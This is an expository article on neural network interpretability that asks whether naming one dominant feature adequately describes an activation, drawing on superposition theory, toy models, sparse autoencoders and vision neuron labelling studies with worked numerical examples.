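# Whether one dominant feature is enough to describe a neural network's activations

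## What it means to describe an activation by one feature

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by constants set during training, adds the results in various combinations and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number the layer outputs is the response of one *neuron*. An *activation* is the whole list of numbers that the network computes at one location for one input. It is a vector, so a layer of 512 neurons gives a point in a 512-dimensional space.

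Interpretability researchers try to work out what such vectors represent. A common shortcut is to name the strongest feature, for example by calling a neuron a "dog" neuron or saying that an activation is about legal language. This can work well or be badly misleading, depending on what else the neuron or vector represents and what the description is for.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. From there on the network keeps one running vector at each token position, the *residual stream*. Attention layers move information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Neither kind of layer overwrites the running vector; each adds its output to it. The residual stream is therefore the sum of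 the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and each bracket holds what one layer's two components added. A sum of dozens of contributions need not be about any one thing. Later layers also take in the stream selectively. Each applies a linear map to it, which picks up some directions and ignores others, so one pair of layers can communicate through a part of the space that other layers never use. There is plenty of room for this: by the count of Elhage and colleagues, the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens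 of thousands in large ones.

### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that the text is in French. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction of their own. When several features are present at once, the model adds up their directions, each multiplied by a strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out this picture, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used it to take apart the activations of a small language model. With an explicit term for what does not fit, it reads

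$$a = b + \sum_i w_i d_i + \text{error}$$

Here $a$ is the activation, and $b$ is an offset that is the same for every input. Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one belonging to feature $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature on this input. Most weights are zero on most inputs. A feature is *active* on an input when its weight is not zero, and *co-activation* is when two or more features are active on the same input.

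The *dominant feature* of an activation is the one with the largest weight. A *single-feature description* keeps that feature's term (and usually $b$) and drops the rest of the sum. *L0* is the number of features a description uses, so a single-feature description has L0 = 1 however many features the activation itself contains.

The formula is a modelling assumption that the evidence only partly supports. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts have directions, from a strong version, in which all of them do. The weak version has good support because simple classifiers can read many properties off activations, and adding a direction to an activation can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. The strong version has known counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting dimensions.

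### A unit across inputs, an activation on one input

"One feature is enough" can be a claim about a unit or an activation. For a unit, it means that a neuron responds to a single concept across all its inputs. Such a neuron is *monosemantic*, while one that responds to several unrelated concepts is *polysemantic*. Researchers check this by testing the same neuron on different inputs. For an activation, it means that the vector for a particular input contains a single feature, which researchers check by examining all the features for that input.

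Neuroscientists have long distinguished two kinds of sparseness. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* uses *population sparseness* to mean that few neurons are active at any given time, and *lifetime sparseness* to mean that each neuron responds to few stimuli. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a study of a model of the visual cortex, describes the two as "surprisingly poorly correlated" for some coding schemes.

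*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes four schemes that the neuroscientist Thorpe devised in 1989 for representing coloured shapes with neurons that are either on or off. With four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen possible objects. A network could give each object its own neuron, using sixteen neurons with only one firing at a time. It could have four colour neurons and four shape neurons, so that a red circle switches on "red" and "circle". It could use only four neurons, since these have sixteen possible on/off settings, one per object; each neuron then fires for eight objects. Or it could use combinations of neurons for colours and other combinations for shapes, so that, for example, neurons A and B together mean green while D and E together mean square.

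| Scheme | One concept describes a neuron | One feature describes an activation |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron for each coloured shape | Yes | Yes |
| A neuron for each colour and each shape | Yes | No, there is a colour and a shape |
| An on/off pattern for each coloured shape | No | Yes |
| Patterns for colours, other patterns for shapes | No | No |

All four combinations are possible, so finding that each neuron represents one feature does not establish whether one feature is enough to describe an activation. In the colour-and-shape scheme, for example, one word accurately describes each neuron, but a one-word description of any activation omits either the colour or the shape.

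The table depends on what counts as a feature. "Red circle" is one feature in the first and third rows and two in the others. In the sixteen-neuron scheme, a *probe* (a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations) could easily detect red by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red objects, but Olah argues that the scheme has no "red" feature. A count of active features therefore means little without a specified list of features to count.

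Training can also produce networks in which only one neuron fires at a time and still has no single meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained models with this restriction, hoping for neurons with clean interpretations, but got polysemantic ones. They explain the result with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Each input contains exactly one feature, and each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, even though its firing shows only that the input contains either A or B.

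### Many features stored, few or many active

*Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra features have to take directions that overlap with others. The cost is *interference*. To read off feature 1, a later layer can take the dot product of the activation with $d_1$, and if other features are active it gets

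$$w_1 + w_2\,(d_1 \cdot d_2) + w_3\,(d_1 \cdot d_3) + \dots$$

in place of $w_1$ alone. Suppose feature 1 is absent, feature 2 has weight 6 and their directions overlap by 0.1. The reading for feature 1 is then 0.6, when it should be zero. Training tends to accept this cost when features are rare enough that they seldom meet.

Superposition and polysemantic neurons are different things, though people often treat them as the same. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two neurons, each representing one feature. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. But the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating back recovers the original features. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes the same distinction between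 features that overlap and features that merely don't line up with neurons. Barez and colleagues add that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that finding polysemantic neurons does not establish it.

Superposition also doesn't determine how many features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) distinguishes four quantities: the largest number of features active on one input ($k$), the number of neurons ($d$), the number of features ($n$), and the number of possible patterns of active features. It assumes that each is much smaller than the next. With 1,000 features and at most three active at a time, there are about 167 million patterns. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) examines how many features fit into a given number of neurons and assumes that few of them are active on any one input. In both papers,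 the number of active features is an assumption about the data.

A small example from Shi and colleagues shows that the same amount of superposition can produce very different rates of co-activation. Two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so the activation is the first feature's value minus the second's. Each feature is on independently with probability $p$. A positive activation means the first feature is on, and a negative one means the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when neither is on. This happens on 1 input in 10,000 if $p$ is 0.01 and on 16 in 100 if $p$ is 0.4, which is 1,600 times as often.

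Olah describes superposition and the free combination of features as competing uses of the same space, because a network that packs in many features has to limit how many occur together. Heavy superposition is therefore some evidence that few features are active at once, but only few compared with the number of dimensions. Forty active features would still be few in a residual stream of 4,000 dimensions, and a description that named only one of them would omit the other thirty-nine.

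### An activation with weights 6, 3 and 2

Suppose an activation has three active features, with weights 6, 3 and 2. Their directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. The offset $b$ has been subtracted, and the error is zero.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the vector is 36 + 9 + 4 = 49. The dominant feature supplies 36 of that, or 73%, but only 6 of the total weight of 11, or 55%. The first figure is higher only because squaring increases the largest term's share. Adding the second feature brings the share of squared length to 45/49, or 92%, which would be a natural place to stop.

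Suppose a later layer reads only the third direction. It gets 2 from the full activation but 0 from the single-feature description, and also 0 from the two-feature description, despite its 92%.

These percentages describe a single vector. Researchers more often report *variance explained*, the share of a dataset's spread around its mean that a description reproduces. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, suppose a dataset has two equally common activations, one with weights 6, 3 and 2 and the other with weights 6, 0 and 0, and we describe both by the dominant feature alone, at weight 6. The total squared length is 49 + 36 = 85, and the description captures 72, or 85%. But the first feature never varies, so all the spread lies in the other two. The mean has weights 6, 1.5 and 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 6.5, while the description's squared errors add up to 13.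 Variance explained is therefore 1 − 13/6.5, or −100%, which means the description is less accurate than using the mean for every activation.

### Three standards for a single-feature description

In the 6-3-2 example, whether naming the first feature is enough depends on what the description is for. At least three standards are in use, and a description can meet one and not another.

One standard is *rebuilding the vector*, which means the description should give back something close to the original list of numbers. The usual scores are variance explained or, for a single vector, the share of squared length, reported along with L0. By this standard the dominant feature scores 73%. Shi and colleagues note that such a score does not test whether the part returned is the part that matters for the model's behaviour.

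A second standard is *predicting a property of the input*. If the three features mean that the text is in French, that it is a question and that it mentions a date, a description that keeps only the French feature predicts the language perfectly but doesn't help with the other two properties. Probes are the usual tool for finding which properties an activation contains, but they can mislead in both directions. The probe for red among the coloured shapes succeeds even though, on Olah's view, there is no red feature. A weak probe result is also poor evidence that a feature is missing. In the one-dimensional scheme with two opposed features, the best linear probe captures only half the variance of each feature however rare the features are, whereas a ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer.

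The third standard is *predicting the effect on the network's output*. To test it, researchers replace the activation with the description, run the rest of the network and measure how much worse the output gets. Suppose the output is a score equal to the reading along the first direction plus ten times the reading along the third. The full activation gives 6 + 20 = 26, and the single-feature description gives 6. If the score used only the first direction, both would give 6 and the description would be perfect. The vector is the same in both cases, so whether the description meets this standard depends on the later layers. For a complete decomposition into features, Bricken and colleagues ask for an account of when each feature is active, a consistent account of its downstream effects, and features that together explain a significant portion of what the layer does.

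In trained networks too, activations can vary a great deal along a direction that has little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues report an example from 2024 work by Braun and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rebuild activations as weighted sums of a few directions from a large learned set. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained only to rebuild activations accurately, used 593 of its learned units on a cluster around one direction along which the activations varied a great deal. A version also trained to preserve the network's output used two. Scrambling that direction at every token after the first barely changed the network's output.

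*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, a small component that the output depends on. A small network is trained to make two independent yes/no judgements about the same input, one an easy linear function of it and the other a hard nonlinear one. The network gets both right on every held-out example, and both answers come from the same kind of linear readout of the last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%. Some of this gap arises because features that a network learns first tend to take up more of the variance, and training on the hard judgement first narrows it. Describing this layer by its dominant feature would reconstruct the activations fairly well but miss one of the network's two outputs entirely. Even the individual neurons that encode the hard feature mostly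 vary with the easy one, so a researcher who labelled each neuron by its strongest concept would tend to label these with the easy feature too.

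## A small trained network in which features appear one at a time or together

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so it is hard to check how many of them one activation contains. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features. They trained a very small network to compress a list of known features into fewer dimensions than there were features and then reconstruct the list, and they looked at which features it recovered. Much of the later theory of superposition starts from this network. Here, the "dominant" feature is the one with the largest weight in an activation.

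An input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network turns the list into an activation $h$ with only $m$ numbers, and then tries to get the list back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that feature $i$ receives in the activation, and the network reads the feature back along the same direction. For a single feature this comes to

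$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum in the middle is the interference from the other active features. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. If the network represents a feature, its direction ends up with a length of about 1. If the network drops the feature, the length is about 0.

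### What training did as features became rarer

In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were dense, meaning active on nearly every input, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spaced around the plane like the corners of a pentagon. The ReLU makes it possible to benefit from representing more than two features. A purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps the top two at any sparsity. A run with 20 features and five dimensions showed the same pattern, and the less important features started to share dimensions first.

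Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. They computed what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all the features, including feature $i$ itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The scores clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes: ¾ for four features forming a tetrahedron in three dimensions, ⅔ for three forming a triangle in two, ½ for an opposite pair, and ⅖ for a pentagon.

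Different shapes often occupy perpendicular subspaces, and features then interfere only with others in their own shape. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Suppose an input contains rock and heads, each at strength 1. The readings are 1 for rock, −½ for paper and for scissors, 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers rock and heads perfectly despite the superposition. Describing this activation with a single feature would leave one of them out.

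### Errors that appear only when features meet

To explain why sparsity matters so much, Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss by the number of active features:

$$L = S^n L_0 + (1-S)S^{n-1} L_1 + (1-S)^2 S^{n-2} L_2 + \dots + (1-S)^n L_n$$

Here $L_k$ adds up the losses for all the combinations of exactly $k$ active features. Each step along the series multiplies the coefficient by $(1-S)/S$, which shrinks towards zero as $S$ approaches 1. There are more pairs of features than single features, $n(n-1)/2$ against $n$, so inputs with two active features are

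$$\frac{(n-1)(1-S)}{2S}$$

times as common as inputs with one. For five features this ratio is 0.5 at 80% sparsity, 0.22 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. $L_0$ only penalises positive biases, so when features are rare enough, $L_1$ largely decides which arrangement wins.

For an active feature with value 1, the one-active loss has two parts:

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

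The left part rewards the network for representing features. The right part penalizes interference on absent features, and it vanishes whenever $W_j \cdot W_i + b_j$ is zero or negative. Directions more than 90 degrees apart therefore incur no penalty as long as only one of them is in use. With a slightly negative bias, the same is true of directions slightly less than 90 degrees apart.

The pentagon uses both devices. If the directions have length 1 and a single feature is active with value 1, the readings before the bias are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings to zero as well, but it also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69, which trained networks offset by lengthening the directions. Any further errors arise only when features are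 active together, and they contribute to $L_2$ and the later terms, which have little weight when sparsity is high.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is the pair of opposed features from the previous section, with $W = [1, -1]$ and $b = 0$. The activation is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the output is $(\text{ReLU}(h), \text{ReLU}(-h))$. With graded strengths in place of features that are simply on or off, there is a little more to see:

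| Input | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |

When both features are active, each is reduced by the value of the weaker one, so the weaker feature drops to zero and the stronger one shrinks. The last two inputs produce the same activation, so no later layer could tell them apart.

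Describing the activation 0.3 as "feature 1 at strength 0.3" meets two of the standards in the previous section, because it rebuilds the activation and predicts the output exactly. It describes the input (0.8, 0.5) poorly, since it misses feature 2 and puts feature 1 at less than half its true strength. But the network had already lost that information when it computed the activation.

Training can settle on this arrangement because sharing a dimension loses less information than dropping a feature when features are rarely active. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features be equally important. Both are active with probability $p^2$, and the average loss when this happens is ⅓, so the expected loss from sharing is $p^2/3$. Giving feature 1 the whole dimension and always guessing the average value for feature 2 has an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$.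 At $p = 0.1$ the losses are 0.003 for sharing and 0.031 for dropping a feature, and at $p = 0.01$ the loss from sharing is about a hundred times smaller. Dropping a feature gives the lower loss only when $p$ exceeds 4/7. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, apply the same reasoning to networks of any width. Adding one more feature opposite an existing one removes an amount of loss proportional to $p$ and adds an amount proportional to $p^2$, so for rare independent features a network without superposition is never the best one.

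Elhage and colleagues checked the two-feature case by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. They found sharp boundaries between dropping the extra feature, sharing the dimension and giving the whole dimension to the extra feature. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, that reports another outcome in a version without biases. When both features are important and frequently active, the two weights can both settle near $1/\sqrt{2}$. The network then outputs the average of the two features in place of each, so (0.8, 0.5) becomes (0.65, 0.65), and we can no longer tell from the activation which feature was dominant.

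The stronger feature survives alone only in the opposite pair. In the triangle, an input of (0.8, 0.5, 0) produces an output of (0.55, 0.1, 0), so both features are weakened but still present. Three equally strong features cancel completely, as Shi and colleagues note, and produce the same activation as an empty input.

### Rare features that still arrive together

In the loss expansion argument, the number of features stays fixed while each one becomes rarer. But if there are many features, several can appear together even when each is rare.

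Take 1,000 independent features, each active with probability 0.01. By the standards of the five-feature experiments these are very sparse. Yet on average ten are active at once. The probability that exactly one is active is

$$1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{999} \approx 0.0004$$

or about 0.04% of inputs. Two active features are five times as common as one, and about 97% of inputs contain at least five. What matters is the product $np$, the average number of active features. For one-feature inputs merely to match two-feature inputs in frequency, each of the 1,000 features would have to be active on only about 0.2% of inputs.

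The dominant feature doesn't stand out much when many features are active together. If $k$ features are active with strengths spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the strongest supplies on average about $3/(k+2)$ of the sum of squared strengths. That is 25% for ten active features and 6% for fifty.

Guo and colleagues tested networks on data with 10,000 equally important features, of which an average of 50 were active on each input. The networks represented more features than they had dimensions at every width they report, even though superposition's errors come from co-activation. Inputs with exactly one active feature essentially never occur in such data, so the one-active term can't explain this result. In narrow networks, some features received directions and others almost none, although all the features were statistically identical. Above a critical width, the networks represented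 all 10,000.

Many features can be active together because each adds only a little interference, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Guo and colleagues approximate the total interference as random noise. Its variance is proportional to the number of active features and, when features greatly outnumber dimensions, inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. If a network represents all 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and 50 are active, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.24, compared with an average strength of 1 for an active feature. The bias and the ReLU can filter out much of this noise.

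The critical width grows roughly as

$$m^* \sim \bar{E} \log\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of active features. Well above it, the loss rises approximately with the square of $\bar{E}$ and falls in inverse proportion to the width. The number of active features therefore has to be small only relative to the width, and an activation in one of these networks typically holds about 50 features that the network reads back together.

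### Features that tend to occur together

So far the features have been independent, but real ones are not. Fur, ears and eyes, for example, tend to appear in the same pictures. The loss from placing two features in opposite directions depends on how often they are active together. It is zero if they are never active together, and rises from $p^2/3$ for independent features to $p/3$ for features that are always active together, which is more than the loss from dropping one of them.

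When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that were never active together, the networks placed the two features in opposite directions. When the features in a pair were always active together, the networks made them perpendicular if there was room and put them side by side if there wasn't. They then trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where all the features in a set were active or inactive together. The directions within each set came out nearly perpendicular. So when only one set is active, the activation contains ten features that barely interfere with each other, even though the network stores twice as many features as it has dimensions. This is about the worst case for a single-feature description, and it arises because training reduces interference most between the features that are most often active together.

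When the network has even less room, correlated features merge. In a network with two dimensions and three pairs of co-occurring features, all six features kept separate directions as long as each was active on at most about 5% of inputs. As the features became more frequent, each pair in turn merged into a single direction that carries only the sum of its two features. A single label for that direction is accurate only if it names the combination.

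Correlations also determine which features end up as neighbours. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks per condition on six classes in two dimensions and compared the angles between classes across networks. The average correlation between the networks' patterns of angles was 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 with inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.92 with globally correlated inputs.

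Elhage and colleagues mostly treated interference as noise for the ReLU to remove. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show that it can also help. They trained the same kind of network on the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of text. Because "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, the network gave them overlapping directions, and the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, in which their combined contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear readout explained 98% of their variance.

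The network reconstructed the word "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input. In real text, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. A researcher who keeps only the "Beatles" term of an activation therefore discards most of the evidence the network uses to recover "Beatles". For a feature like this one, a single-feature description can fail to convey even the feature it names.

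Tight compression favours such arrangements. Related words clustered together when the network had 200 dimensions, and the clusters weakened at 800. They returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. Ivanov and colleagues make a similar distinction between *incidental* interference, where unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, and *structural* interference, where features share dimensions because they are related. Both can occur in one network. At 800 dimensions and with a threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found 522 words that a linear readout could recover and 4,073 that needed a nonlinear one.

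### From the toy network to language models

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks. They were much less sure about the regular shapes, and their caution seems right. Prieto and colleagues point out that researchers have found clusters of related features and circles of months inside language models, which look more like the arrangements expected from correlated data than like tetrahedra and pentagons.

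Some evidence for superposition in language models is indirect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) compares toy networks that represent about as many features as they have dimensions with others that represent all 10,240 of their features. In the second kind, loss falls in inverse proportion to width, and Guo and colleagues report that the study found the same pattern in open-source language models. They also cite work on small models trained to imitate a larger one, whose loss stops improving when their width is below a threshold of the form $\bar{E} \log(n/\bar{E})$. The theory of superposition predicts both findings, but Shi and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established the mechanism behind the relationship between loss and width.

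A more direct approach tries to measure superposition without knowing the true features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and add up how strongly each latent responds over many inputs. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total, the number of *effective features* is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

which equals 100 for 100 latents with equal shares and less when a few latents take most of the total. A layer is in superposition if $F$ exceeds its number of neurons. On 100 toy networks, where the right answer is available, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the count for one early MLP layer is 5,600 in one place in the paper and about 10,000 in another. Even the lower figure is roughly eleven times the number of neurons by the paper's own ratio.

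Such a count does not measure how many features are active together, because each $p_i$ is a total over all inputs. A thousand latents that share the total equally give $F = 1{,}000$ whether one or fifty of them are active on each input. Heavy superposition in Pythia-70M is therefore compatible with either few or many features being active on each input.

Bereska and colleagues also found transformers with hardly any superposition. They took models that reverse or sort short sequences and forced their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The models used about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When the number of dimensions fell below that, the features did not start to share dimensions, and performance collapsed. They think this is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, which is the dense case that Elhage and colleagues began with.

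In a further experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each between −1 and 1. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. For example, a neuron might have weight 2 for feature 1 and −½ for feature 2, followed by a ReLU. If only one of the two features is active at a time, any response above 0.5 must come from feature 1, but a response of 0.4 could mean that feature 1 is at 0.2 or that feature 2 is at −0.8. A researcher who looked only at the inputs with the strongest responses would see feature 1 every time and wrongly conclude that the neuron responds only to that feature.

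## Vision neurons and image positions labelled with one concept

The same mistake is easy to make with real vision networks, where researchers have long named neurons after the images that activate them most. Most of these networks are *convolutional*. A convolutional neuron repeats one small calculation at every position of an image, so its response is a grid of numbers, called an *activation map*. The responses of all the neurons at one position form its activation vector. Here, a neuron's dominant feature is the concept that best matches its responses across many images, and a position's dominant feature is the one with the largest weight in its activation vector.

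### Choosing the concept with the largest overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling of neurons. They assembled a large collection of images with labelled regions for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each neuron, their method finds the threshold that the neuron's response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It enlarges the activation maps to the size of the images and keeps the pixels above the threshold, which form the neuron's mask $M$. It then compares the mask with the labelled regions $L_c$ of every concept $c$, using a score called *intersection over union* (IoU):

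$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum |M \cap L_c|}{\sum |M \cup L_c|}$$

The sums cover the images that have labels of the relevant kind. A score of 1 means the mask and the concept match exactly, and 0 means they never overlap. The neuron counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and its label is the concept with that score.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A neuron's mask covers 10,000 pixels. Dogs cover 20,000 pixels, 3,000 of them inside the mask, and horses cover 12,000 pixels, 2,100 of them inside the mask. The scores are

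$$\text{dog: } \frac{3{,}000}{10{,}000 + 20{,}000 - 3{,}000} = 0.111 \qquad \text{horse: } \frac{2{,}100}{10{,}000 + 12{,}000 - 2{,}100} = 0.106$$

Both scores are far above 0.04, but the neuron is labelled only "dog". Dogs make up 30% of the mask, horses make up 21%, and the other 49% is neither. The label also depends on how much space each concept takes up in the images. If horses had covered 10,000 pixels, with the same 2,100 inside the mask, their score would have been 0.117 and the label would have been "horse", even though the neuron's behaviour was the same.

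Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one neuron may detect several concepts, and they mention one that responds to both horses and dogs. They keep only the top-ranked label for their analysis. They wanted to compare layers and networks by counting the distinct concepts that neurons detect, and a single label per neuron is convenient for that. Single labels are also easy to check. The researchers showed people the image regions that most activated each neuron and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by humans. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only neurons that people had already found interpretable, 194 of the 256 in the last layer.

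A second test checked whether a search through 1,197 concepts might find a label for anything. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of that last layer with random rotations, which preserve all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concludes that neurons are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes. So the labels reflect something about individual neurons. But a neuron could pass both tests and still respond to a second concept, especially one that activates it less strongly.

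### Neurons that respond to several concepts

The best-known example of such a neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a subtle visual property, researchers can start from noise and adjust an image until it strongly excites the neuron. The images made this way contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common shape or texture.

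Olah and colleagues also traced how a network comes to mix concepts. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car neuron. They interpret this as superposition, which works here as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Labelling each of these neurons with its strongest concept would produce a list of dog detectors and omit the car feature, which the network still represents.

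In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) allowed a label to combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. In the invented example, "dog OR horse" would score 5,100/36,900, or 0.138, which is higher than either concept alone. They applied this method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, using the same 0.5% threshold as Bau and colleagues. Their search starts from single concepts and repeatedly extends the ten best formulas by one concept, keeping the ten best each time.

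The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One neuron's best single label, "bullring", scored 0.05, while a formula of three concepts scored 0.12 and one of ten scored 0.17. The ten-concept formula shows that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Single labels also made different neurons look alike. Fifteen neurons were labelled "pool table", whereas 97% of the three-concept formulas belonged to only one neuron.

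A neuron with a long formula may still have a single meaning. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The others had a unifying idea, though the list of concepts sometimes had no word for it. For example, the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails. A single label would describe it well if "vertical rails" were on the list.

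The discarded concepts can affect the network's output. One neuron that supports the class "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not make this error, so it seems to come from this network's particular mixture of concepts.

The improvement in IoU is hard to interpret on its own, because adding concepts gives the search more ways to fit the same mask. But the search may also miss better formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that keeping only the best few candidates at each step doesn't guarantee the best final formula, and puts the work needed in Mu and Andreas's setting at $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations. The score of 0.099 is therefore a lower limit on the best score for formulas of this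 length.

### Responses below the top 0.5%

All of these labels describe a neuron's strongest responses. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also labelled the weaker ones. They sorted each neuron's nonzero responses into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the best three-concept formula for each range. The network was again a ResNet-18. Some neurons responded to one theme across the ranges, such as a neuron whose stronger responses were to streets in more specific settings. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

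The average IoU was 0.05 for single labels, 0.08 for formulas that describe only the strongest responses, and 0.15 for the five-range method. Most of the increase to 0.15 is misleading, because the weakest range scored 0.27 and the strongest only 0.09, barely above the 0.08 for a single formula. In the weakest range, 93% of the neurons La Rosa and colleagues examined had generic labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", and they got the same kinds of labels from untrained networks. These labels score well because they cover so much of every image, and they reveal little about what the neuron has learned.

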